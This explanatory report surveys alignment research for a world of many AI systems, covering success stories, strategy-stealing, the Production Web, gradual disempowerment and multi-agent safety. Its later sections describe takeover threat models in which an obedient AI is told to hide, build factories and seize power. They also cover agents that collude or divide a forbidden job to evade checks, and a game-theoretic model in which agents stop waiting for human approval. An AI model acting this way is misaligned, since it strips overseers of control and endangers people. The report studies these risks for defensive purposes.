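# Alignment research for a world of many AI systems: cooperation, misuse safeguards, defense and accountability

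## Success with many AI systems: the basic picture

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Much of its technical work has concerned one system and the people who instruct it. A smaller body of work considers a world in which many companies, governments and individuals have their own capable AI systems, which bargain and compete on their owners' behalf.

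A world is usually called multipolar when several actors hold comparably powerful AI systems and none can dictate to the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts AI safety writing, defines the term more loosely as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and points to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the idea. The looser definition would also cover a world where one company is far ahead but refrains from using its lead.

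The AI industry is already roughly multipolar. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, describe Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic overtaking one another all year, followed by open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that still beat the best systems of a year or two before. AI Futures Project's forecasters had earlier written a scenario in which a single company dominated the American race. Their *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents a new scenario, based on the field at the start of 2026, in which the same three companies lead at the end of the year and the leader's two rivals trail by only a month. This pattern may not last, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research might turn a small lead into a large one.

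### Five success stories

Two researchers can both say they work on "safe AI" and mean quite different things by it. One way to find out what they mean is to ask for their success story, a scenario that describes how AI safety research would lead to a good outcome and under what conditions. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, collected and compared five such stories. All of them involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, either as the means of success or as something to prepare for.

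The Sovereign Singleton, the most ambitious, is a superhumanly intelligent system that takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. A Pivotal Tool is used by its owners for one decisive act, such as shutting down every rival AGI project, and then stops and waits for instructions. In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the major powers agree to hold back the most capable AI, and people use safe, limited systems that might cure diseases, for example, while researchers work out how to build something stronger. A Research Assistant helps a project that is already ahead extend its lead, helping to set up one of the other stories.

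Only the Corrigible Contender, of the five, treats lasting competition between comparable systems as normal. Dai rates it very differently from the other four.

| Story | Autonomy of the AI | Difficulty of the safety problem | Capability lead required | Tolerates performance lost to safety | Needs strong global coordination | Controlled access | Reliance on human safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
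| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | High | Yes | No | Yes | Low |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | Yes | No | Yes | High |
| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | None | No | No | No | High |
| Interim Improver | Low | Low | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Low | Some | No | Yes | Medium |

### The Corrigible Contender

A Corrigible Contender is a semi-autonomous AGI that is corrigible, meaning open to correction, and has no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on what it understands to be the short-term preferences of some person or group, and competes on their behalf for resources and ultimately for influence over the future. It competes with similar systems serving other users, and with any unaligned systems that exist.

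A shipping firm, for example, might own an AI system that negotiates contracts, plans routes and guards the firm's network. If the owners tell it to drop a deal halfway through, it does. A rival firm might have a system just as good. Each system only has to work out what its owners want now and keep them powerful enough that their wishes still matter later, so nobody has to write down what humanity values.

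The story is attractive because it requires no capability lead. A contender only has to keep up with the others, whereas whoever builds a Singleton or a Pivotal Tool must be well ahead of everyone else, or rivals could resist.

Keeping up is demanding, however, which is why Dai put "no" under tolerance for performance lost to safety. Many safety measures reduce performance. A system that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't, and a developer that gives up a risky training method may end up with a weaker model. A project with a long lead can absorb such losses, but a contender falls behind, and the losses compound. Suppose an aligned and an unaligned system begin with equal resources, and the aligned one's holdings grow by 8 percent a year against the other's 10. After thirty years the aligned system has about 37 percent of the total, and after a hundred years about 14.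 These figures are only illustrative, but they show why safe systems in this story have to be very nearly as good as unsafe ones, which is a hard technical task. A flat "no" may be slightly too strict, because no one would fall behind if everyone had to accept the same loss of performance. But arranging that would take the sort of agreement that this story is meant to do without.

Dai's contender has the advantage of not assuming strong global coordination to keep unaligned competitors from arising. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024) that a lasting moratorium on advanced AI would take an unprecedented level of global coordination, with tight control over access to computing power. Without such coordination, however, aligned systems may have to exist alongside some that are not aligned with anyone.

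The story also doesn't assume controlled access, and it is the only one of the five that doesn't. Anyone may have an AI system, so nobody has to decide who deserves the technology, and power is less likely to concentrate in a few hands. But a system that faithfully serves its user will also help one who wants to poison people, unless someone has built in a reason for it to refuse.

The last dimension, reliance on human safety, is how much a story depends on people behaving well. AI safety researchers ask whether a machine will behave well once it has more power or meets situations unlike those it learned from, and Dai asked the same about people. Aligned AI could give its users power faster than they mature morally. It could also offer them something like today's addictive games but far stronger, or sincerely try to help by giving them philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely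 persuasive. The contender story relies heavily on human judgment because humans stay in charge, and on the judgment of a great many people because access is open.

How heavily this kind of success relies on human safety depends on what "preferences" means. A system that follows whatever its user says today inherits all of the user's mistakes. One that follows what the user would want after some reflection inherits fewer, so "medium" might be a fairer rating than "high". Dai called his ratings for human safety and difficulty subjective, and readers disputed several entries.

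### The defense-dominant story

Dai's list does not include a defense-dominant world, in which protecting against an attack is easier or cheaper than carrying it out. Later writers added it, most of them drawing on "defensive acceleration", a term that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced in 2023. In this story, many powerful systems can exist side by side if governments and developers steer AI toward protective technology so that it stays ahead of offensive technology, because no attacker could then do irreparable damage.

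Convergence Analysis discussed defensive acceleration as one of three "theories of victory". A theory of victory is similar to a success story, and pairs a desired end state with a strategy for reaching it. The group said the end state should hold for hundreds or thousands of years and leave humanity free to change its mind about what it wants from AI. The other two theories, a moratorium and a single AI-backed enforcer, provide security by preventing rival systems from appearing, while defensive acceleration lets advanced AI spread. The group judged defensive acceleration plausible but challenging, and perhaps better as a complement to a moratorium than on its own.

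*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic. It argues that defenders must secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. If attackers can win in any single domain that is enough for a takeover, strong defenses elsewhere don't help. The essay doesn't settle whether offense or defense has the overall advantage, but it concludes that a world of many AI systems might remain in existential danger even after researchers had solved alignment.

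The contender story and the defense-dominant story fit together fairly well, because the first describes the AI systems and the second describes the conditions under which it would be tolerable for everyone to have one.

### Counting humans and systems

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Single-system alignment is the task of getting one AI system to do what its principal wants. Whether that task is most of the problem or only a part of it depends on how many principals and systems there are, and Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, introduced a notation for this. They treated the relationship between people and AI as delegation, and counted the humans first:

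- single/single: one person and her coding assistant
- single/multi: one company running a fleet of agents
- multi/single: a town whose residents share one traffic-control system
- multi/multi: a market in which buyers and sellers all send agents

An institution can count as a single human if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, though Critch and Krueger left open when an institution meets that condition. They also allowed that the same machinery can sometimes be viewed as either several systems or one composite system.

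Real products blur the categories further. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, describes three kinds of principal for one model: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and the end users. Even an ordinary chatbot conversation is therefore arguably multi/single, though it looks like the purest case of single/single.

Critch and Krueger also argued that single/single situations tend not to last. Once a powerful system exists, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce what it does. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after anyone learns to delegate well to one powerful system, there will probably be more people with a stake in it, more systems like it, or both. The industry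 that FAR.AI described five years later, with three leading developers and many capable open-weight models, roughly matches this prediction, although those models are much weaker than the systems that most worried Critch and Krueger. Critch has since argued that aligning each system separately would not make such a world safe.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a multi-principal setting, agents acting for different principals interact. Things can go wrong even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal, as a standard example from game theory shows.

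Two companies, A and B, each run an AI agent that does exactly what its owner wants. Each agent must choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice and with no binding agreement. Cooperating might mean running a slower, safer version of some service, and defecting might mean running the fast one. The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
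|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B can reason the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

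A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. If both players cooperate, either could get 5 instead of 3 by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Making the agents more faithful to their owners would not change this, because they are already completely faithful.

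Changing the game can help. Suppose someone can identify a defector and impose a penalty of 3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1, so cooperating becomes the better choice in both cases. Repetition can also help. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Defecting first gains an agent 2 once and loses it 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain as long as the players can expect at least one more round on average. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, however, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

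The table also leaves out everyone except A and B. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the 3s come out of their customers' pockets.

### The parts such a world needs

With no dominant system to impose terms, agents that serve different principals need ways to cooperate when their interests partly conflict. Groups of agents also have to be safe as groups, which includes not cooperating at other people's expense, and testing each agent alone may not establish that. Open access lets people who mean harm use capable models, so the world needs safeguards against misuse and defenses for when those safeguards fail. It also needs accountability, because a penalty like the one above works only if somebody can tell which agent defected and who is responsible.

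## Would aligned systems be enough?

Even if alignment research succeeded and anyone who wanted an obedient AI system could have one, rival owners would still exist, and unaligned systems might too. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training models on human feedback, argued that under certain conditions, people with aligned AI could expect to keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Others think that people could lose that influence, or their lives, even with AI systems that follow instructions.

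### Copying any strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) builds on an argument by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. If unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control 99 percent, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group can pursue influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each of the hundred players should expect about 1 percent of the influence over the long-run future, and people together would keep about 99 percent.

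The strategy-stealing assumption is the step that needs defending. Under this assumption, people with resources similar to an unaligned AI's can match whatever it does to shape the distant future and gain about as much influence. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy because the first player could adopt it.

Christiano asked for *flexible* influence because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only goal is to build factories would first need land, energy, computing power and allies. People with aligned AI can acquire the same things and decide later what to do with them. Without aligned AI, they couldn't keep up with the unaligned system, because they would have no safe way to use the kind of intelligence it has.

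The symmetry also requires equal growth. Suppose users of aligned systems start with 90 percent of all resources, which grow by 20 percent a year, while everyone else starts with 10 percent, growing by 30 percent. The two holdings are equal when

0.9 × 1.2^t = 0.1 × 1.3^t, so t = ln 9 / ln(1.3/1.2) ≈ 27 years.

The aligned users still have 80 percent of the wealth after ten years, but only 14 percent after fifty. When they are overtaken, they are about 150 times richer than when they started, so they might not feel anything had gone wrong. If safety reduced their growth by only one percentage point, to 29 percent against 30, they would stay ahead for about 285 years. Like the Corrigible Contender story, then, the argument requires alignment to be possible without putting its users at much of a disadvantage.

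Christiano discussed several ways the assumption could fail. The table lists those that matter most in a world of many systems, with the research each seems to call for.

| What could go wrong | Why people couldn't copy the strategy | Research need |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is too hard or too costly | Their own AI would be unsafe or slower | Cheap, reliable single-system alignment |
| Human bodies are fragile | An AI could threaten people with a disease that does it no harm | Biological and other defenses |
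| People are open to persuasion | Manipulation might change what they want | Trustworthy advice and protection from manipulation |
| Some values bargain better than others | A player with less to lose can make more credible threats | Cooperative AI and commitment devices |
| Unaligned AI may be reckless | It might accept a risk of war that people would refuse | Enforceable agreements, defense |
| People care about other things | They spend resources on the present | Mostly a matter for institutions |
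| People hand resources to unaligned AI | They believe it is a good idea at the time | Testing, misuse safeguards, accountability |

The table includes different kinds of losses. If people with 90 percent of resources spent two thirds of their share on the present, they would have 30 left against everyone else's 10. If both shares then grew at the same rate, those people would keep 75 percent of the influence. Christiano thought that caring less about the long term might cause a one-time loss of this sort. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

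Dai's more serious objection was that unaligned competitors would exploit the mistakes a corrigible AI inherits from its user, and that some strategies may be too subtle for the user to understand, let alone copy. Christiano replied that the relevant short-term preference is closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". The AI would work out which resources were worth having, using everything its unaligned rivals knew.

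Dai suspected that "short-term preferences" had a narrow meaning when the topic was safety and a broad one when it was competitiveness. The two goals do conflict, because a system competes better when its owners leave more of the strategy to it, but their approval then becomes weaker evidence of what it is doing.

Even if all this works, the argument concerns only people's share of the total. Taylor's hundred players divide a fixed total that none of them can destroy. If a war or an exhausted planet can shrink the total, people might keep 99 percent of it and still have very little.

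### A million operations

About half of Critch's motivation for writing *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) was his worry that aligning one system with one person (single/single alignment) was inadequate. He separated alignment from existential safety, which means preventing harm on the scale of human extinction. AI safety writers often conflate the two. An aligned system can still add to a danger that many owners create together.

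Critch compared alignment research with earlier work on AI capabilities. Most capabilities researchers had seen their work as a stepping stone to safe and useful products, and the field later came to feel that they hadn't looked far enough ahead. He thought alignment researchers would repeat the mistake if they saw aligning one system with one user as a stepping stone to a safe society and stopped there.

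He wanted computer scientists to anticipate what the public would one day demand of AI companies. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as unachievable if the necessary technique is ten years away than if researchers have already published it.

His post also contains a calculation about scale. Imagine a million AI-related operations, each with a small chance of causing some outcome that must never happen. If the operations are independent and each is safe with probability p, all of them are safe with probability p^1,000,000. To be 55 percent sure that nothing goes wrong,

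p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994,

or about 99.99994 percent. At 99.9999 percent, the chance that all million are safe falls to 37 percent. At 99.99 percent it is practically zero.

Testing can't easily establish such a number. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. A tester would need about five million such trials to support Critch's figure, and the result would apply outside the test only if conditions there were the same.

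The calculation assumes independence, though, and a million copies of one model may share the same flaw. Such correlated failures make a clean record more likely and any failure far worse. The figure also applies only to operations that could each cause the catastrophe alone, which few ordinary transactions could. For harm that builds up, such as pollution, the limit is an average: if a million operations must together cause less than 100 units of damage, each may cause at most 0.0001. (Critch's post has a number ten times smaller, apparently a slip.)

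The obvious response is to make each system more reliable, so none of this counts against alignment research. But it does undermine the habit of calling a system simply "aligned" when it still has a very small chance of failure. To show that alignment might not be enough, Critch needed an account of what happens when many systems compete, and he offered one the following year.

### The Production Web

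Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. The main story begins with software that helps managers and soon does most of their job. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost all companies automate. The most automated firms do business fastest with one another. Companies in construction, materials, real estate and utilities gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

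For a long time life seems good. Workers leave with generous severance pay, and goods are very cheap. The firms switch from banks to faster digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts can find no harm, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. When people finally agree that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

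Critch then retold the story with different people. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give way. The story ends the same way each time. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process and compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there whoever is in front, and a member who wanders off will usually catch up. In the Production Web, the pressure to produce keeps everyone moving toward the same outcome.

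He made the same point with the example of a "flash war", in which two countries each build a system to detect an attack and promise to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. It makes little difference whether the machine retaliates by itself or a human officer does so on its advice. More accurate detectors would help, but the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause.

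Critch proposed two kinds of remedy. One is to give each system strong preferences against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with each other. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary.

The firms in the Production Web may not have aligned AI, however. Critch describes their systems' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. Readers of the post objected that an aligned AI chief executive would produce and trade as fast as any other, but would tell the board where things were heading and pass the proceeds to shareholders, who would spend some of the money on food and clean air.

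The story holds up better if alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose a board meets its AI executive every week to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to stop asking, even after it warns them that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well. Every company's board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but none will do so alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and loosening supervision is how a board defects. One could still call the resulting system misaligned, since it does what nobody wants. Better alignment methods would also help if they made supervision so quick that boards gained little by dropping it. But an agreement among the boards would solve the problem too, and research on a single system won't produce one.

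Much then depends on the size of the competitive advantage. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that people reinvest, and one group reinvests 95 percent while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. By the time the others are 10,000 times richer, the group's holdings have fallen by only about 31 percent relative to theirs. A group that bears a small, steady cost to keep people safe and comfortable would therefore remain competitive for a very long time. Critch's scenario is much more plausible where a delay of a few weeks could mean losing a market or a war.

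### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do now. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread through. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

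AI could remove the influence people have over the economy through what they earn and spend. For more than a century, labor received about 60 percent of US national output, and that income paid for much of the consumer spending that companies responded to when deciding what to make. If machines do the work, that income goes to whoever owns the machines, or to the machines themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues pointed to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also depend less on its citizens. It could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or side with a crowd, with AI systems. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to lose the people who spread it. That limit weakens if AI systems can pass ideas to one another.

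Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people stay rich but lose influence, like the aligned users above, who were 150 times wealthier but on their way to becoming a minority. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

Using a healthy system to correct an unhealthy one can make people more dependent on the healthy one. If the state taxed AI and shared out the money, for example, people would depend on the state for their income just when the state stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

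Even if every AI system follows its instructions, society as a whole can drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore concluded that aligning individual systems is not enough. They proposed measuring how many important decisions AI makes, limiting its role in some of them, and building AI delegates that could represent ordinary people at machine speed. They also called for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human ends. They expected limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopted them might fall behind, and they acknowledged that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the drift.

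Their argument exposes a gap in Christiano's. Copying a strategy takes resources, and for most people the main resource is their own labor. Aligned AI helps people who own property keep their share, but by itself it does nothing for someone whose wages have disappeared. Widespread stock ownership or redistribution could fill the gap. Whether either would last depends on whether votes and legal rights keep their force once the people who hold them are no longer needed.

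*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, offers an explicit guess that these risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since human decision-makers are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better while increasing people's real control over events.

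This seems right but incomplete. Someone who hires a good lawyer hasn't lost control of the case, as long as they can still dismiss the lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose the equivalent power over AI systems. The same fear applies to the reply's other suggestion, that society could deal with such problems as they emerge. It could do so only while people still had enough leverage to make changes.

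Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, made the different criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and resist, but it mostly explains why resistance might fail. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but he doesn't claim that the future would be safe. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI alone could set off sudden social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

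### Could aligned systems fix the rest?

A more general reply to both Critch and Kulveit is that people with capable AI that truly served them could ask it to solve the remaining problems. It could warn a government that a race was heading for disaster, draft a treaty and work out how to verify it. It might also design better ways for AI systems to cooperate. Such a treaty could have only a few parties, since a small number of governments control most of the world's economic output and military force. Their leaders have good reason to prevent their own deaths, and have so far avoided nuclear war.

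The reply works best when the danger is plain, the parties are few and all of them would lose, and less well when some would gain. Scientists have warned clearly about climate change for decades, but governments have still done too little, partly because the costs and benefits fall on different people. A better adviser wouldn't remove that difficulty. Bargaining also may not get easier as everyone becomes smarter. Two countries in an arms race might both have excellent AI diplomats, each trying to be the first to commit to a position it couldn't back down from. The advice also has to come in time, because a company that has already given up supervising its AI, or a country that has automated its retaliation, may be unable to act on it.

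Alignment research would still be valuable whether one project pulls far ahead or many stay level. Making safety less expensive and quicker to achieve would make a careful project more likely to win in the first case, and make all the projects more likely to accept it in the second. A company might agree to spend 1 percent more on training for the sake of safety, but it probably won't agree to spend a hundred times more and wait three years. Trustworthy systems would also make it easier to build treaties, delegates and defenses. The case for work on many-system problems is compatible with all this, since it depends only on alignment leaving some failures in place that AI may not repair quickly enough.

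### Attack by obedient systems

The arguments so far mostly involve competition, accident or drift, but Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) described how obedient AI could lead to catastrophe if one person gave it a terrible order.

Herd expected the first AGIs to obey the people in charge of them, partly because obedience is easier to build than good values and partly because such people like power. He doubted that the first project to succeed would carry out a pivotal act, as in the Pivotal Tool story, to stop anyone else from building AGI. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try it. Without such an act, more and more groups would own self-improving systems. Sooner or later one owner might tell a system to hide, build its own factories, grow stronger and take over. Herd thought that whoever attacked first would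 probably win, and he compared the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players.

The risk of such an attack grows with the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of launching one in any year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then 0.9 percent with nine owners, about the number of nuclear-armed states, and 63 percent with a thousand. Better alignment wouldn't lower these chances, because the systems already do as they are told. Systems that refused such orders might lower them, but they would no longer simply be serving their owners.

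Two of Herd's premises are in tension. If a surprise attack can permanently defeat every rival, then a pivotal act should also be feasible, since the two are much the same. The premises are compatible if such an act is possible but would cause so many deaths that decent people put it off until someone worse acts first.

The argument also depends on attackers having a large advantage. They may have one with engineered diseases but not with many other threats, and results from models of attack and defense vary. Defenders would also have aligned AI, and probably far more of it. Christiano's argument suggests that this should help them a lot, except where an attacker can threaten something that only people need, such as breathable air.

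After discussing the essay with readers, Herd thought humanity could survive for a time if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems. Surviving indefinitely, he thought, would require the systems to find ways to coordinate that no human had yet thought of. He hoped the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI would see the danger, agree to stop the technology from spreading, and share its benefits widely enough for other countries to accept the deal.

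## How safe agents can form unsafe groups

Herd's attack begins when an owner gives a terrible order. A group of AI agents can also do harm that no owner ordered and that no agent could or would do alone.

A company might have two agents, one that can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak customer data on its own, and testing either one would confirm this. But if the first can send messages to the second, together they can leak all of it. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member does, so being unable to leak data does not compose.

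*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes two ways that safe agents can form an unsafe group. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, or it may have a dangerous ability that none of them has.

Sensible behavior by each member can also add up to a bad result. Suppose a thousand agents decide in turn whether a news story is true. Each checks the story and gets the right answer 70 percent of the time, and each can see what the earlier agents decided. If the first two accept a false story, the third should accept it too, even if its own check points the other way, because two checks outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third starts afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

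0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16 percent,

assuming that an agent with evenly balanced evidence goes by its own check. If all thousand had decided separately and then voted, the majority would almost never be wrong.

This is an information cascade. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) trace this and several other group effects to one agent's output becoming another's input. They point out that people design the rules of these exchanges, including who sees what and in which order. Hiding the verdicts until every agent has answered would end the cascade without changing any agent.

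But someone has to be able to change the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organization runs, systems in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the last two, a failure may arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls.

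### Three failures and seven risk factors

Pierucci and colleagues discuss a 2025 taxonomy that sorts group failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, as when two rescue drones search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, as when agents for two towns pump a shared aquifer dry. Collusion is cooperation that harms others and goes against the rules or the wishes of the agents' principals, as when rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high.

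The same taxonomy lists seven risk factors that can lie behind any of these failures. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent can't prove that a machine works, so a sale that would suit both sides falls through. |
| Network effects | One agent's mistaken order passes through a whole chain of suppliers. |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep the agents that win negotiations, and those turn out to be the ones that bluff. |
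| Destabilizing dynamics | Trading agents sell because others are selling, and the price collapses. |
| Commitment problems | Two agents would gain from a truce, but neither can show that it will keep one. |
| Emergent agency | Agents that each do one narrow job together pursue a goal that none of them has. |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a forbidden job among agents that each see a harmless part. |

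A list like this helps people know what to look for. But as Pierucci and colleagues object, it can't show which conditions are enough to cause a failure, or whether the failure appears only above a certain number of agents. Answering those questions takes experiments or explicit models.

### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

One such model concerns corrigibility, which here means openness to correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when together. It extends a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017 for one agent and one human.

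In the original game, the agent is considering an action worth *u* to the human, but it is unsure of *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. It counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative. If the human never errs, the agent is always corrigible, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones.

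Real overseers make mistakes, so the model has the human approve the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent will therefore wait if it is unsure of itself and expects the overseer to judge well, but not if it is confident enough. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

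For several agents, Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions. Everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, and in every equilibrium each agent must find waiting at least as good as its other options. (They consider only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

Their example is a company with two possible advertising campaigns, an agent in charge of each, and one manager who can stop either. An agent that acts launches its campaign without the manager's approval. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The table shows each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

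| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting, so it waits. Agent 2 also waits when agent 1 is off. But if both are on and agent 2 waits, agent 1 gets 0.41 by acting and 0.39 by waiting, so it acts. And if agent 1 acts, agent 2 gets 0.10 by acting and 0.03 by waiting, so it acts too. Both acting is the only equilibrium, although each agent expects it to be much worse than both waiting. This happens because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

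The general test is how much an agent's action adds, given what the other agent does. If agent 2 launches its campaign, agent 1 can change the total from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, a difference of 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The expected difference is well above the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16.

If the two profits added up, the other agent's campaign wouldn't affect the comparison, so individually corrigible agents would always form a corrigible group, however many there were. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because slight departures from it remove the guarantee, though some groups can still be corrigible. For example, if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will no longer wait once the other acts, because its total of 0.55 is over the limit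 of 0.5. An agent that expects 0.2 will still wait, because its total is only 0.35.

The model has one overseer, and the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. They know they disagree, yet neither changes its mind. Real agents might talk and agree to wait. A deeper limitation is that a corrigible agent in this model waits because it has calculated that waiting is its best option. An agent that accepted correction regardless of its calculations would also wait in a group, so the result is mainly evidence against relying on incentives alone.

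In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a second example, in which two countries, each with its own AI system, face a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system does better by acting only if it puts the chance that the other will act above two-thirds, so waiting is fairly stable, but a bad enough scare could lead the systems to act.

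### Copies that fail together

Critch's calculation about a million operations assumed independent failures, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one agent fails that day, but the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If the agents always fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 fail on the other day. Both groups average one failure a day, but a short test would probably make the second group look safer.

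Correlation also makes agents worse at checking one another. If an agent and its reviewer each fail on a proportion *p* of tasks, both fail on the same task with probability

p² + rp(1 − p),

where *r* is the correlation between their failures. With *p* at 1 percent, that is one task in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but about one in 200 if the correlation is 0.5. Anderson accordingly recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family of models.

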